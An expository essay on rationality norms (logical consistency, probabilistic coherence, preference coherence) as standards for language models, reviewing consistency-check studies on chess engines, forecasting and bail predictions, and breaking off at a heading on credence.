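# Rationality norms as a standard for AI systems that were not built to satisfy them

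## What rationality norms are, and why language models were not built to meet them

A rationality norm is a rule about how beliefs or choices must fit together. One such rule forbids believing both a claim and its negation. These rules come from logic, probability theory and decision theory. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on rationality traces logic to antiquity and the other two to the seventeenth century. The theories build on one another, since an error in classical logic also breaks the rules of probability, and decision theory uses probability.

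Philosophers and psychologists have long judged human thinking by these theories. Since about 2019, researchers have also applied them to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text piece by piece by estimating what is likely to come next. Nobody built these programs to satisfy the theories' rules, and they often break them. People disagree about whether the rules are still a good standard for such systems, and the debate is harder to follow because the word "consistency" is used for several different properties.

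### Logic, probability and choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* gives the example of someone who believes that Ann is either at the museum or at the concert, that she is not at the museum, and that she is not at the concert. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but all three could not. Answers to logically related questions are logically consistent when they can all be true together. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives a more direct case of inconsistency, believing both that Paris is in France and that it is not, and points out that the norm may not specify how to repair the inconsistency. At least one belief must be given up, but logic alone does not determine which. Consistent beliefs can also be false, as when someone firmly believes that Ann is at the concert and nowhere else, but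 she stayed at home.

Most beliefs come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1, and a set of credences is probabilistically coherent when it obeys the axioms of probability. Coherent credences in a claim and its negation must therefore sum to 1. A forecaster violates this rule if she has credence 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not. She values a ticket that pays $1 if it rains at 70 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry at 60 cents. If she buys both for $1.30, exactly one pays out, and she loses 30 cents whatever the weather. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each acceptable at the agent's own credences but together guaranteeing a loss.

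Another consequence is that a conjunction, "A and B", can never be more probable than A, because the probability of A equals the probability of A with B plus the probability of A without B, and the last term cannot be negative. In October 2026, *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues) tested this rule on Jev, a commercial model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. Jev had to choose which was more probable, that a person held a certain job or that the person held the job and also belonged to an activist group. It chose correctly in all 500 responses to the well-known version of the problem, but wrongly in all 500 responses to an adapted version, with average confidence above 94%. Across 30 such problems, it broke the rule in 54% of responses.

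Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. Accuracy is how often answers are right or, for probabilities, how close they are to the outcomes. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.9 and no rain 0.1 is coherent, but if the day is dry, her rain forecast scores 0.81, worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by giving each a probability of 0.5.

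The norm for choices is preference coherence, which requires that one stable ranking, or one utility function (a number for how good each outcome is), can explain them all. Someone who picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea violates this norm, because no ranking of the three drinks could explain all three picks. When outcomes are uncertain, decision theory multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and ranks the options by the sum. Nothing else, including how the options are worded, may affect the ranking. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) gives the example of a treatment with a 10% death rate and another with a 90% survival rate. Most people lean towards the treatment described by its survival rate, though the two figures describe the same prospect.

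### Other things called consistency

A chatbot may give different answers when asked the same question twice, because the software usually picks each word at random according to the probabilities that the model assigns. Repeat agreement means giving the same answer when the question is repeated. Many papers call it self-consistency. Paraphrase stability means giving the same answer when the question is reworded, and it is often called semantic consistency, or just consistency.

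Neither property guarantees any of the three norms. A program that answers "yes" to everything has perfect repeat agreement, and rewording a question never changes its answer, but it says yes to both "Is Paris in France?" and "Is Paris outside France?". Conversely, a model can give answers that are logically consistent within each conversation but differ the next day.

Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, surveyed research from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition of consistency. Some authors defined it to suit their own experiment, and some gave no definition. The survey divides logical consistency alone into several kinds, including negation (opposite statements should get opposite verdicts), symmetry (swapping two texts should not change the verdict on how they relate) and transitivity (if X implies Y and Y implies Z, then X implies Z).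 The term "self-consistency" has changed most in meaning. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses it for how often a model, asked to judge its own earlier output, applies a concept the same way it did when producing that output.

"Reliability" is similarly ambiguous. Here, as in ordinary speech, a reliable system is one whose answers people can depend on to be right in use. In psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, the word means only that scores are stable. Some work on language models uses it in a sense close to this. *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (2022) uses the word in its title to mean agreement across paraphrases. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable only in the psychometric sense.

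A consistency test can measure any of these five properties: logical consistency, probabilistic coherence, preference coherence, repeat agreement, and paraphrase stability. It checks answers against each other, so it needs no answer key. The result means little unless the reader knows which property the test measured.

### How developers train a language model

Training starts with a very large body of text, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the penalty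 would have been a little smaller, and repeats this over the whole body of text. The result is a pre-trained model, which has been trained only to predict text and has not yet had any further training on feedback or tasks.

Most people never use a model in that state. Developers go on to fine-tune it, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Hofweber and colleagues describe in outline. People rate the model's outputs. Developers use those ratings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would rate an output. They then adjust the original model's weights so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings. Raters can reward helpfulness, brevity, elegance or truthfulness. For recent models, developers commonly add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions.

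Each stage of training scores one piece of output at a time. The prediction penalty applies to one token in one passage. A rater may mark down a reply that contradicts itself, but she does not see what the model told someone else. The program that checks a mathematics answer does not compare it with the answer to a related problem. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) makes the general point that training objectives mostly treat each input independently, while many of the properties people want are relations between several answers.

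Training could still produce consistency as a side effect. True statements never contradict one another, so if training made every answer true, the answers would also be consistent. But where the model is wrong or unsure, nothing in the training objective makes its errors agree with each other. The training text helps little because its many authors contradict one another, and checking every answer against every other would take more computation than any system has.

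### Requirement, measure and target

People put a rationality norm to three different uses, and much of the argument about language models runs them together.

As a requirement, the norm applies to the system itself, which is at fault when it falls short. Only some things can be subject to such a requirement. Hofweber and colleagues contrast a person who holds contradictory beliefs with a toaster. The person is irrational because rationality norms apply to her and she violates them. The toaster is arational, meaning that rationality norms don't apply to it, so its lack of coherent beliefs is not a failure. To treat coherence as a requirement on a language model, one has to show that the norm of coherence applies to the model.

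An evaluator can use the norm as an outside measure of a model's outputs. A railway timetable has no beliefs, but if one page lists a train at 9:10 and another lists the same train at 9:40, a traveller knows that at least one page is wrong. Likewise, if a model's answers contradict each other, an evaluator knows that at least one is wrong, whether or not the model has beliefs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science similarly treats whether to credit AI systems with reasoning as largely a conceptual matter, and whether their behaviour conforms to the norms as "a wholly empirical question".

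Designers can use the norm as a target by writing it into the training objective. For instance, they can add a penalty for disagreement between related answers, with a weight that sets how much agreement matters relative to the rest of the objective. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines consistency training as any procedure that encourages similar outputs across related inputs without supplying the correct outputs.

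The closest parallel in philosophy is the work of Steinberger (2019), in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*. He separates directives, which guide a reasoner from the inside, from evaluations, which set a standard for judging a state of belief, and from appraisals, which ground praise and blame. His evaluations resemble the evaluator's measure. Directives and appraisals belong with the requirement, since both suppose an agent who could follow the rule or deserve criticism for ignoring it. (There is no designer in his scheme, because nobody designs human reasoners.)

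Steinberger also shows why the separation matters. If one ought to believe everything that follows from one's beliefs, then anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic ought to believe every theorem, including those whose shortest proof has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. This rule is useless as guidance, and it would be unfair to blame someone for falling short of it. It may still serve as an ideal against which to compare states of belief, because an evaluative standard need not be one that anybody can follow. A norm for language models can likewise suit one purpose and not another. A contradiction may give an evaluator excellent evidence of error even if the model believes nothing. A useful measure can also make a poor target if it is too easy to meet, as when the program that always says "yes" meets two of the five properties.

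### From human subjects to language models

Psychologists tested people against rationality norms, and researchers disagreed about whether violations were defects, before language models existed. In the 1960s Peter Wason studied how people reason with "if–then" rules, and from the early 1970s Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented errors in judging probability. Their best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken woman with a record of political activism, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second option, although it cannot be more probable than the first. Herbert Simon had already argued that people with limited resources do well to use simple rules of thumb, and Gerd Gigerenzer and others later stressed that how well such a rule works depends on the environment.

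An early large test of language models measured paraphrase stability. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) observed that training does not explicitly target consistency, and tested whether it had emerged anyway. They wrote 328 sentence patterns for 38 factual relations, such as "*Homeland* premiered on" and "*Homeland* originally aired on", each followed by a blank for the model to fill. For relations with a single right answer, they compared every pair of patterns and counted how often the model gave the same answer for both. They also restricted the model to plausible candidates, which made the task easier.

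The best of the models, BERT-large, gave matching answers for 61.1% of pairs. It was right 48.1% of the time on the standard wording, but right on every wording for only 29.5% of facts. These are averages over relations that differed widely. Its answers matched more often on facts it got right under at least one wording (65.2%) than on facts it never got right (48.1%), so consistency and knowledge went together to some extent. But Elazar and colleagues also included a baseline that ignores the subject of the sentence and always gives the most common answer for the relation, and it was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate.

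Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, followed psychologists in defining rationality as reasoning by the rules of logic and probability. They tested seven models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard, Claude 2 and three sizes of Llama 2) on twelve tasks, mostly from Kahneman and Tversky's work. Each model did each task ten times. They recorded whether each response was correct and whether it was human-like, meaning either soundly reasoned or wrong in the way people typically are. GPT-4 was correct with sound reasoning in 69.2% of its responses and Claude 2 in 55.0%. The smallest Llama 2 was wrong in 77.5%, and the largest gave no answer in 41.7%.

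Most of the models' mistakes differed from those people make. The models miscalculated, reasoned illogically, or reasoned to the right answer and then stated a different one. Easier wordings that help people mostly failed to help the models, perhaps because the training text already included the classic wordings. The same model could also get a task right on one run and wrong on the next. GPT-4, for example, solved the Linda problem in six of ten runs.

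Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi count that variation as a further form of irrationality, but the data don't require so strong a reading. They left the models' random sampling at its default setting, as most users would, so part of the variation came from the sampling. Apart from the repeats, their study didn't test consistency. It scored responses against known solutions, which measured accuracy on problems about logic and probability. Sacco (2025), in *Biases, evolutionary mismatch and the comparative analysis of human versus artificial cognition*, replied by questioning abstract rationality as a benchmark for both people and machines, arguing that many human biases may have been well adapted to life in small foraging societies.

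Both sets of results are out of date. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) report in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* that newer models no longer make the classic errors on the classic problems. But the models averaged 0.59 on counterintuitive probability problems, against 0.96 on textbook ones, and their scores fell by more than 20% when the experimenters disguised famous puzzles.

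There are three competing positions on how to interpret such findings. The first is that consistency tests are useful when nobody knows the right answer. The second is that coherence norms apply to some language models as they apply to people, because those models have something close enough to beliefs. The third, which opposes both, is that ideal coherence is the wrong standard for any system with limited time and computation. The positions differ on four questions: whether moving closer to an unreachable ideal is an improvement, whether consistent models give more accurate answers, whether coherent preferences make a system more trustworthy, and whether training for consistency makes a model better.

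## The case for consistency tests when the right answer is unknown

An evaluator can use a rationality norm as an outside measure to tell that at least one of two conflicting answers is wrong, as with the train listed at two different times. This argument assumes only that the questions have true answers and that logic rules out some combinations of answers. It does not require an answer key or the assumption that the model has beliefs.

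In many of the cases where people most want to check a model, they don't know the right answer. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2035. When a court jails a suspect because he might reoffend, nobody learns what he would have done if released. And once a program is better than every human at a task, people can no longer grade its individual decisions. Chess players, for example, can see that a program wins its games, but they can't tell whether its assessment of a particular position is correct.

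### What a conflict between two answers proves

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave the argument a general form. They assumed that each input to a model has a true answer, even if nobody knows it. A consistency check pairs a relation P between inputs with a relation Q between answers, such that whenever inputs satisfy P, their true answers satisfy Q. The evaluator finds inputs that satisfy P and checks whether the model's outputs satisfy Q. If they don't, at least one output is wrong.

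In one of their examples, a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. A team can't win without surviving the group stage, so the model must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of doing that. Here P is the fact that winning requires surviving the group stage, and Q is the rule that the probability of winning must not exceed the probability of surviving. A person can verify both without knowing anything about football. Software engineers have used the same method, called metamorphic testing, since the late 1990s for programs whose individual outputs are hard to check.

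A single inconsistency proves that a model has made an error, but no number of passed tests proves that the model is correct. The simplest kind of test shows how lopsided this evidence is. Suppose a model answers N yes/no questions and the negation of each, giving 2N answers. The correct answers to each pair are one yes and one no. If the model gives the same answer to both questions, exactly one answer is wrong. If it gives different answers, either both are right or both are wrong. Let v be the share of pairs with the same answer twice, and w the share with two wrong answers. The model then gives vN + 2wN wrong answers out of 2N, so its error rate is v/2 + w.

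The evaluator can count v. She can't count w, because a pair with two wrong answers looks just like a pair with two right ones. Suppose a model answers 200 pairs and 30 of them conflict. Then v is 0.15, and at least 7.5% of the model's answers are wrong. The true figure could be 7.5%, if the model got the other 170 pairs right, or 92.5%, if it got them all wrong. A model without a single conflict could have any error rate from 0 to 100%. The test therefore puts a floor under the error rate and no useful ceiling over it. (The program that answers "yes" to everything is an odd exception. All of its pairs conflict, which leaves no room for w, so its error rate must be exactly one half.)

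*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes the same asymmetry between two experts who take one test. If they disagree anywhere, they can't both have a perfect score, but if they agree everywhere, no scores are ruled out. Corrada-Emmanuel uses this to design alarms for language models that grade the work of other models. The user sets a minimum score, and the alarm goes off when no possible answer key would let every grader reach it. For example, if two graders give yes/no verdicts and disagree on 30 of 100 items, they have made at least 30 errors between them, so at least one has scored 85 or less.

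Consistency tests can miss a large share of errors. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) found that 60% of the wrong answers GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave to financial questions were highly consistent across altered versions of the question.

### When the answers are probabilities

A forecast of 0.6 isn't right or wrong in the way that a "yes" is. If the event doesn't happen, the forecaster can fairly reply that she gave that a 40% chance. So the claim that at least one of two conflicting answers is wrong must be restated before it applies to forecasts.

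Suppose a model gives 0.6 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. The probabilities supported by the evidence must sum to 1, so at least one forecast is off by 0.1 or more. The Brier score penalizes the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so the forecasts together score 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, whereas forecasts of 0.5 for both would score 0.50. In general, if the two forecasts sum to 1 + d, subtracting d/2 from each lowers the total penalty by d²/2, whichever statement is true. Inconsistency reveals only a minimum error, because coherent forecasts can still be far from the outcome, as when a model gives 0.9 to rain and 0.1 to no rain on a day that stays dry.

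Consistency violations also vary in size. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, point out that nobody should discard an election model because it gave a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next. Almost every forecaster would fail a pass-or-fail test, so they measure the profit a trader could guarantee by correcting the forecasts. In their imaginary market, a trader who moves the price of a claim from p₀ to p earns log p − log p₀ if the claim is true and log(1 − p) − log(1 − p₀) if it is false. She chooses new prices to maximize her guaranteed profit, which is −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)) for a forecast p on a claim and q on its negation.

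The formula gives about 0.01 for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, and Paleka and colleagues count any score that high or higher as a failed check. It gives about 0.057 for forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, although both pairs miss a sum of 1 by 0.1. The higher score for the second pair seems right, because the difference between 1% and 11% usually matters more than the difference between 50% and 60%, for example to someone deciding whether to buy flood insurance.

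### Chess programs, forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues began with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that plays far better than any human. Leela scores a position from −1, a certain loss for the player to move, to 1, a certain win. All the chess tests measure logical consistency, because positions that are equivalent under the rules have the same true value.

In chess, only pawns and castling depend on which way the board faces, so rotating or reflecting a position with neither leaves the game unchanged. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 such positions, applied seven rotations and reflections to each, and recorded the largest difference in Leela's evaluation. It exceeded 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. Taking the largest of several differences raises these rates. They made three other checks on 400,000 positions from master-level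 games. When the players swapped places, so that White had Black's pieces and Black had White's, the evaluation shifted by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of cases. When a player had just one legal move and made it, which can't change the value of the game, the figure was 6.3%. It was 19.5% when the player made the move Leela recommended, though a little drift is normal there because uncertainty shrinks as a game goes on.

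Some of the rare large failures were serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could force mate. The check exposed a blunder that a beginner could recognise by comparing the two estimates.

The rates depended on how long Leela searched and which positions the testers chose. When Leela examined 3,200 positions per evaluation instead of 400, the rate of shifts of more than 0.05 after a recommended move fell from 19.5% to 6.5%. An evolutionary algorithm that bred positions to maximise the inconsistency found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling did. The share v depends on both the model and the set of questions.

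Fluri and colleagues tested forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, asking each question several times and taking the median answer. They called a consistency violation strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | Requirement | Property tested | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Forecasts for an event and its opposite sum to 1 | Probabilistic coherence | 52.6% | 10.9% |
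| Paraphrase | Rewording the question leaves the forecast unchanged | Paraphrase stability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Sports records and running totals move only one way over the years | Logical consistency | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | Probabilistic coherence | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Both sides of the last equation are the probability that A and B both happen. GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on everything except this check, and Fluri and colleagues suggest that complicated checks may keep exposing failures after models have mastered the simple ones. The figures support that less firmly than they seem to, because part of the contrast between 10.9% and 58.8% comes from the choice of scale. For negation, the size of a violation is the distance between the sum of the two forecasts and 1. For Bayes' rule, it is the square root of the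 difference between the two sides, so a difference of only 0.04 reaches the threshold.

The responses showed that many of GPT-3.5-turbo's worst negation violations happened because the model overlooked the word "not", or reasoned about the right event and then reported the probability of the opposite one. These errors in reading and reporting are weak evidence of how well the model can predict events. The test still counted them, and anyone who relied on those forecasts would have received the wrong number.

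Later models also failed consistency tests. Paleka and colleagues wrote ten checks for forecasters and ran them on several models, including o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length before answering. It failed the negation check on 58% of pairs made from prediction-market questions and 52% of those made from news articles. Their threshold was stricter than that of Fluri and colleagues, so o1-mini was not necessarily worse than GPT-4. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested six newer language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 500 chess positions without pawns and on the same positions rotated by 180 degrees. Each model's two evaluations were within three pawns' worth of each other in at most 10.6% of the pairs.

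The models in that experiment often wrongly declared the rotated position illegal. Depending on the model, only 32 to 366 of the 500 pairs received two ordinary scores, and averaging over those pairs hid most of the failures. An evaluator who drops refusals from the count will therefore underestimate v. The failure rate is also weak evidence about positions from real games, because Hu and colleagues made the test positions by playing random moves and then deleting every pawn.

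In the third field, law, Fluri and colleagues trained a small language model to predict whether a case involved a breach of the European Convention on Human Rights. They then measured how often its predictions changed when they reworded one fact in each case. The predictions rarely changed when they picked the fact at random, but half of the "no violation" predictions flipped when they reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily.

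They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to release suspects on bail, using real criminal records. For each of 1,560 suspects, they wrote ten variants with a slightly better or worse record, changing only the charge or the number of earlier offences. In 78 cases (5%), the model treated a suspect more favourably when his record was worse. Only ten of the 78 were reversals between "yes" and "no". In the rest, the model switched to or from "undecided", an answer the instructions didn't allow.

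This check measures logical consistency only if we accept that a worse record should never help a suspect get bail. Fluri and colleagues chose to ask about bail with this in mind. Earlier studies had asked whether the suspect would reoffend, but beyond some point an extra crime on the record could conceivably make another one less likely, and a model that predicted this would not be inconsistent. Most people will accept the premise about bail, but it comes from ethics and law rather than logic, and the conclusion that the model erred is no more certain than that premise.

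### A test that covers every implication

Each of these checks covers one pattern, so a forecaster who passes the negation check may still fail on conjunctions. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes a way to run all possible checks on a set of answers at once. He takes the method from representation theorems in decision theory, which state that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some well-defined objective, such as a probability measure or a utility function, could account for it.

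The "if" half, that any agent with coherent probabilities will pass the checks, is familiar. Andrews's argument depends on the converse, that if a model's answers satisfy the axioms, some probability measure fits all of them. No further test of the same answers could then show them to be incoherent. Passing a list of hand-picked checks can't guarantee this.

Bruno de Finetti published the theorem for probabilities in 1937. It concerns a finite list of events, each with a stated probability. De Finetti proved that nobody can make a Dutch book against these probabilities if and only if they extend to a full probability measure, one that also covers every combination of the listed events.

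To apply the theorem, the evaluator lists every way in which the events could turn out together. Call these ways the states, ω₁ to ωₘ. A bettor then places a stake bᵢ on each event Eᵢ. A positive stake means that he buys a bet on the event from the model at its stated price pᵢ, and a negative stake means that he sells one to the model. Each bet earns him bᵢ(1 − pᵢ) if the event happens and −bᵢpᵢ if it doesn't. A computer looks for the stakes that make his worst result as good as possible:

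L(p) = the maximum over b of [the minimum over states ωⱼ of Σᵢ bᵢ(1ᵢⱼ − pᵢ)], subject to Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here 1ᵢⱼ is 1 if event Eᵢ happens in state ωⱼ and 0 otherwise. The limit on the stakes makes L(p) the largest sure loss per unit staked that anyone can impose on the model. It is zero exactly when the stated probabilities are coherent. Finding L(p) is a linear program, which computers solve routinely.

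If a model assigns probability 0.6 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, the bettor can set both stakes at −½, which means selling the model half a ticket on each. A whole ticket pays 1 if it wins. The model pays 0.3 for each half-ticket, or 0.6 in total, and gets back 0.5 from the winning one, so it loses 0.1 whether the claim is true or false. No other stakes guarantee the bettor a larger profit. With stakes b₁ on the claim and b₂ on its negation, the bettor earns 0.4b₁ − 0.6b₂ if the claim is true and 0.4b₂ − 0.6b₁ if it is false. The average of these is −0.1(b₁ + b₂), which can't exceed 0.1 when the absolute values of the stakes total at most 1. A guaranteed profit can't exceed the average, so L(p) is 0.1.

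At least one of the two forecasts also had to be off by at least that same 0.1. By the duality theorem of linear programming, L(p) always equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set, where distance means the largest gap between a stated probability and its coherent counterpart. So whatever coherent probabilities the evidence supports, at least one of the model's answers is off by L(p) or more. The sure loss is therefore a floor on error for forecasts, as v/2 is for yes/no answers, and readers who don't care about imaginary bets can treat it simply as a distance.

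The linear program can catch inconsistencies that single checks miss. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and a model gives each candidate a 0.4 probability of winning and a 0.6 probability of losing. The model passes the negation check for each candidate, but its three probabilities of winning sum to 1.2. The linear program finds this inconsistency without a check designed for it. The bettor sells a third of a ticket on each candidate, takes in 0.4, pays out a third, and keeps about 0.067 whoever wins.

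The guarantee covers the answers that the evaluator collected, and the next question she asks may still reveal an incoherence. The number of states can also grow very fast. Thirty events with no logical connection have 2³⁰ possible combinations, more than a billion, so the evaluator has to work with small groups of events or with events that she has tied closely together. She must also decide which answers belong to one forecaster. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role within each batch, such as that of a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that a model's answers in different roles ought to agree. He treats different descriptions of the same event as part of the test, so a model that gives them different probabilities has violated the axioms too. (He proposes similar tests for spending choices, and suggests using the size of the violation as a penalty in training.)

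None of this affects the hidden share w. Andrews says that coherence is not enough, because the probability measure behind a model's answers could be terrible. For example, a forecaster who believes everything in a ten-year-old newspaper can still have L(p) = 0.

### Objections

Randomness in the model's choice of words accounts for less than 20% of GPT-3.5-turbo's strong violations on the paraphrase check. Fluri and colleagues tested this by asking the identical question four times instead of using four paraphrases. About 6% of the repeated sets showed a strong violation, compared with around 30% for real paraphrases. They didn't run the same control for the other checks, though taking the median of several answers will have removed some of the noise there too.

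If a model answers "yes" to two questions that can't both have that answer, at least one of its answers is wrong, whether the conflict came from chance or from a fixed misconception. The conflict therefore establishes a minimum amount of error whatever its cause. The cause does affect the remedy, because averaging over repeated answers reduces noise but doesn't correct a misconception.

Faulty question pairs are a greater threat, because they can create violations where the model made no mistake. If two supposed paraphrases differ in meaning, a good forecaster should answer them differently. One of Fluri and colleagues' published examples has this flaw. The first wording is about whether armed conflict between the United States and China will lead to at least 100 deaths before 2050, while another refers to 100 casualties. In military usage, casualties include the wounded, so 100 casualties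 are more likely than 100 deaths. The researchers checked their paraphrases by hand but acknowledge that they may have missed some unsound ones.

The error estimate can be corrected for faulty pairs if their share is known. If a share f of the pairs is faulty, in the worst case all of them are among the conflicts, and the floor on the error rate drops from v/2 to (v − f)/2. In the earlier example, with v at 0.15, six faulty pairs out of 200 would lower it from 7.5% to 6%. An evaluator can estimate f by having people inspect a sample of the pairs. The correction matters more as models improve. If v and f are both 0.02, the floor is zero, and the test no longer shows that the model makes any errors. Faulty pairs are less of a risk in formal settings than in ordinary language, since a computer can rotate a chessboard without changing its meaning. Even there, 223 of the 500 positions that Hu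 and colleagues rotated had allowed castling before the rotation but not after it. They kept such pairs only if a strong chess program gave both versions nearly the same value.

A system can pass many consistency checks even if its forecasts are useless. Paleka and colleagues mention a forecaster who answers 50% to every question. She passes the negation check because 0.5 and 0.5 sum to 1, and the paraphrase check because she never changes her answer. She also passes a check that her forecast for a claim equals the average of her forecasts given that some other event does or doesn't happen, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. In all, she satisfies seven of the ten checks on the list. The three she fails involve either multiplying conditional probabilities or the probability of "A or B". For example, she gives "A", "B without A" and "A or B" a 50% chance each, when the third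 number should be the sum of the other two.

An evaluator who asks the right questions can therefore catch her easily. In a race with three candidates, her probabilities add up to 150%, and the penalty under Andrews's linear program would be a sixth of the stake. An evaluator should use many kinds of check, or run the full linear program on events with a rich logical structure. The case of the old newspaper is worse, because a coherent forecaster with a false picture of the world will pass every check. Paleka and colleagues report that their consistency scores correlated with accuracy among the forecasters they tested, but logic doesn't guarantee the same for other forecasters.

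Another doubt is whether the violations matter, since Leela beats every human player despite contradicting itself on thousands of positions. Fluri and colleagues gave two versions of the chess program Stockfish enough search time to match Leela's results in head-to-head games. One version evaluated positions with a neural network and the other with rules written by human experts. Although the two were about equally strong, swapping the players shifted the neural network version's evaluation by more than 0.05 in 25.0% of positions, compared with 16.4% for the rule-based version.

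Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, repeated an earlier test of Stockfish that had found violations of every rule. They reproduced the violations under the original conditions, which included a shallow search. The violations became much rarer with deeper searches and realistic positions, and beyond a certain depth the method stopped revealing anything. Martin and colleagues concluded that metamorphic testing was "not yet an effective technique for finding faults of Stockfish".

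These results limit what an evaluator can infer. An inconsistency at a shallow search depth shows an error only in the shallow search, and a player who lets the program think for longer never receives that evaluation. The number of inconsistencies also doesn't measure playing strength, which depends on being less wrong than the opponent over a whole game. But Fluri and colleagues claimed only that individual evaluations were wrong, and winning games doesn't refute that. The harm from an undetected error depends on how the model is used. A chess program that misjudges one position in a thousand will still win most of its games, and its other moves can make up for a bad one. If a court wrongly jails a suspect because of a model's error, the model's correct judgments in other cases don't make up for the harm to that suspect.

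## The case that coherence norms apply to some language models

Hofweber and colleagues argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* (revised November 2025) that some language models are irrational when they contradict themselves, in the same sense as a person is. This goes further than saying that at least one of two conflicting answers is wrong, which an evaluator can tell without deciding whether the model believes either. They argue that other models are arational, as a toaster is, and that the difference depends mainly on what a model's training was for.

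### Belief and the aim of truth

The argument starts from a common view in philosophy, that truth is the standard of correctness for belief. Suppose a novelist imagines that it is snowing in Lisbon, and her brother believes that it is. If it isn't snowing there, he has made a mistake and she hasn't, although both have the same scene in mind. On this view, his state is a belief partly because it ought to be true. This is a claim about what the state is for, so a false belief is still a belief, just as a weak heart still has the job of pumping blood.

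Hofweber and colleagues grant that language models have internal states that represent the world. In a pre-trained model, such a state is correct if it helps to predict the training text, and that text is inconsistent. Suppose most web pages headed "Does this herbal remedy work?" are by enthusiasts who answer "yes", and most pages headed "Is this herbal remedy useless?" are by sceptics who also answer "yes". A model that predicts both kinds of page well will answer "yes" to both questions. Making it coherent would make its predictions worse, so Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a pre-trained model is generally arational. People, by contrast, learn from the world, which contains no contradictions even when witnesses disagree about what happened.

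A pre-trained model can be more accurate than its training text. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He compared the probability a model gave the correct solution with the total probability it gave all the wrong solutions his error generator could have produced. A model that copied the frequencies in the text would give the correct solution 50% of the combined probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave it 59.0%. When the errors followed one false rule for each type of problem, the share was 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter.

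In this experiment, training on prediction favoured the truth when the falsehoods were irregular, but not when they formed a system. The one exception was a false rule that spoiled only the first multiplication in each solution. Training favoured the truth over this rule, and Krestnikov has no explanation for it. The overall result fits the claim that a pre-trained model's own standard is fidelity to its training text. A model that repeats a systematic falsehood from that text does nothing wrong by this standard.

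According to Hofweber and colleagues, developers can give a model's states the aim of truth in several ways. One is to fine-tune the model on people's ratings. If the raters reward truthful answers, the states that produce those answers acquire the function of being true. Connecting the model to a camera could have a similar effect, by making its states respond to its surroundings as ours respond to what we see. Developers can also select the training text for its truth. Text that merely happened to be accurate would not be enough, because the model's only standard would still be the text.

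If a model's states aim at truth, a norm of logical consistency follows. Two contradictory states can't both be true, so a model that has both must fall short of that aim. The norm covers how a model's states fit together at a given time. Hofweber and colleagues don't extend it to how beliefs should change with new evidence, because they find nothing in present language models that clearly counts as evidence. When an engineer edits a model's weights to correct a fact, the model hasn't reasoned its way to a new belief, but the norm still applies to the resulting states.

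### A definition of credence

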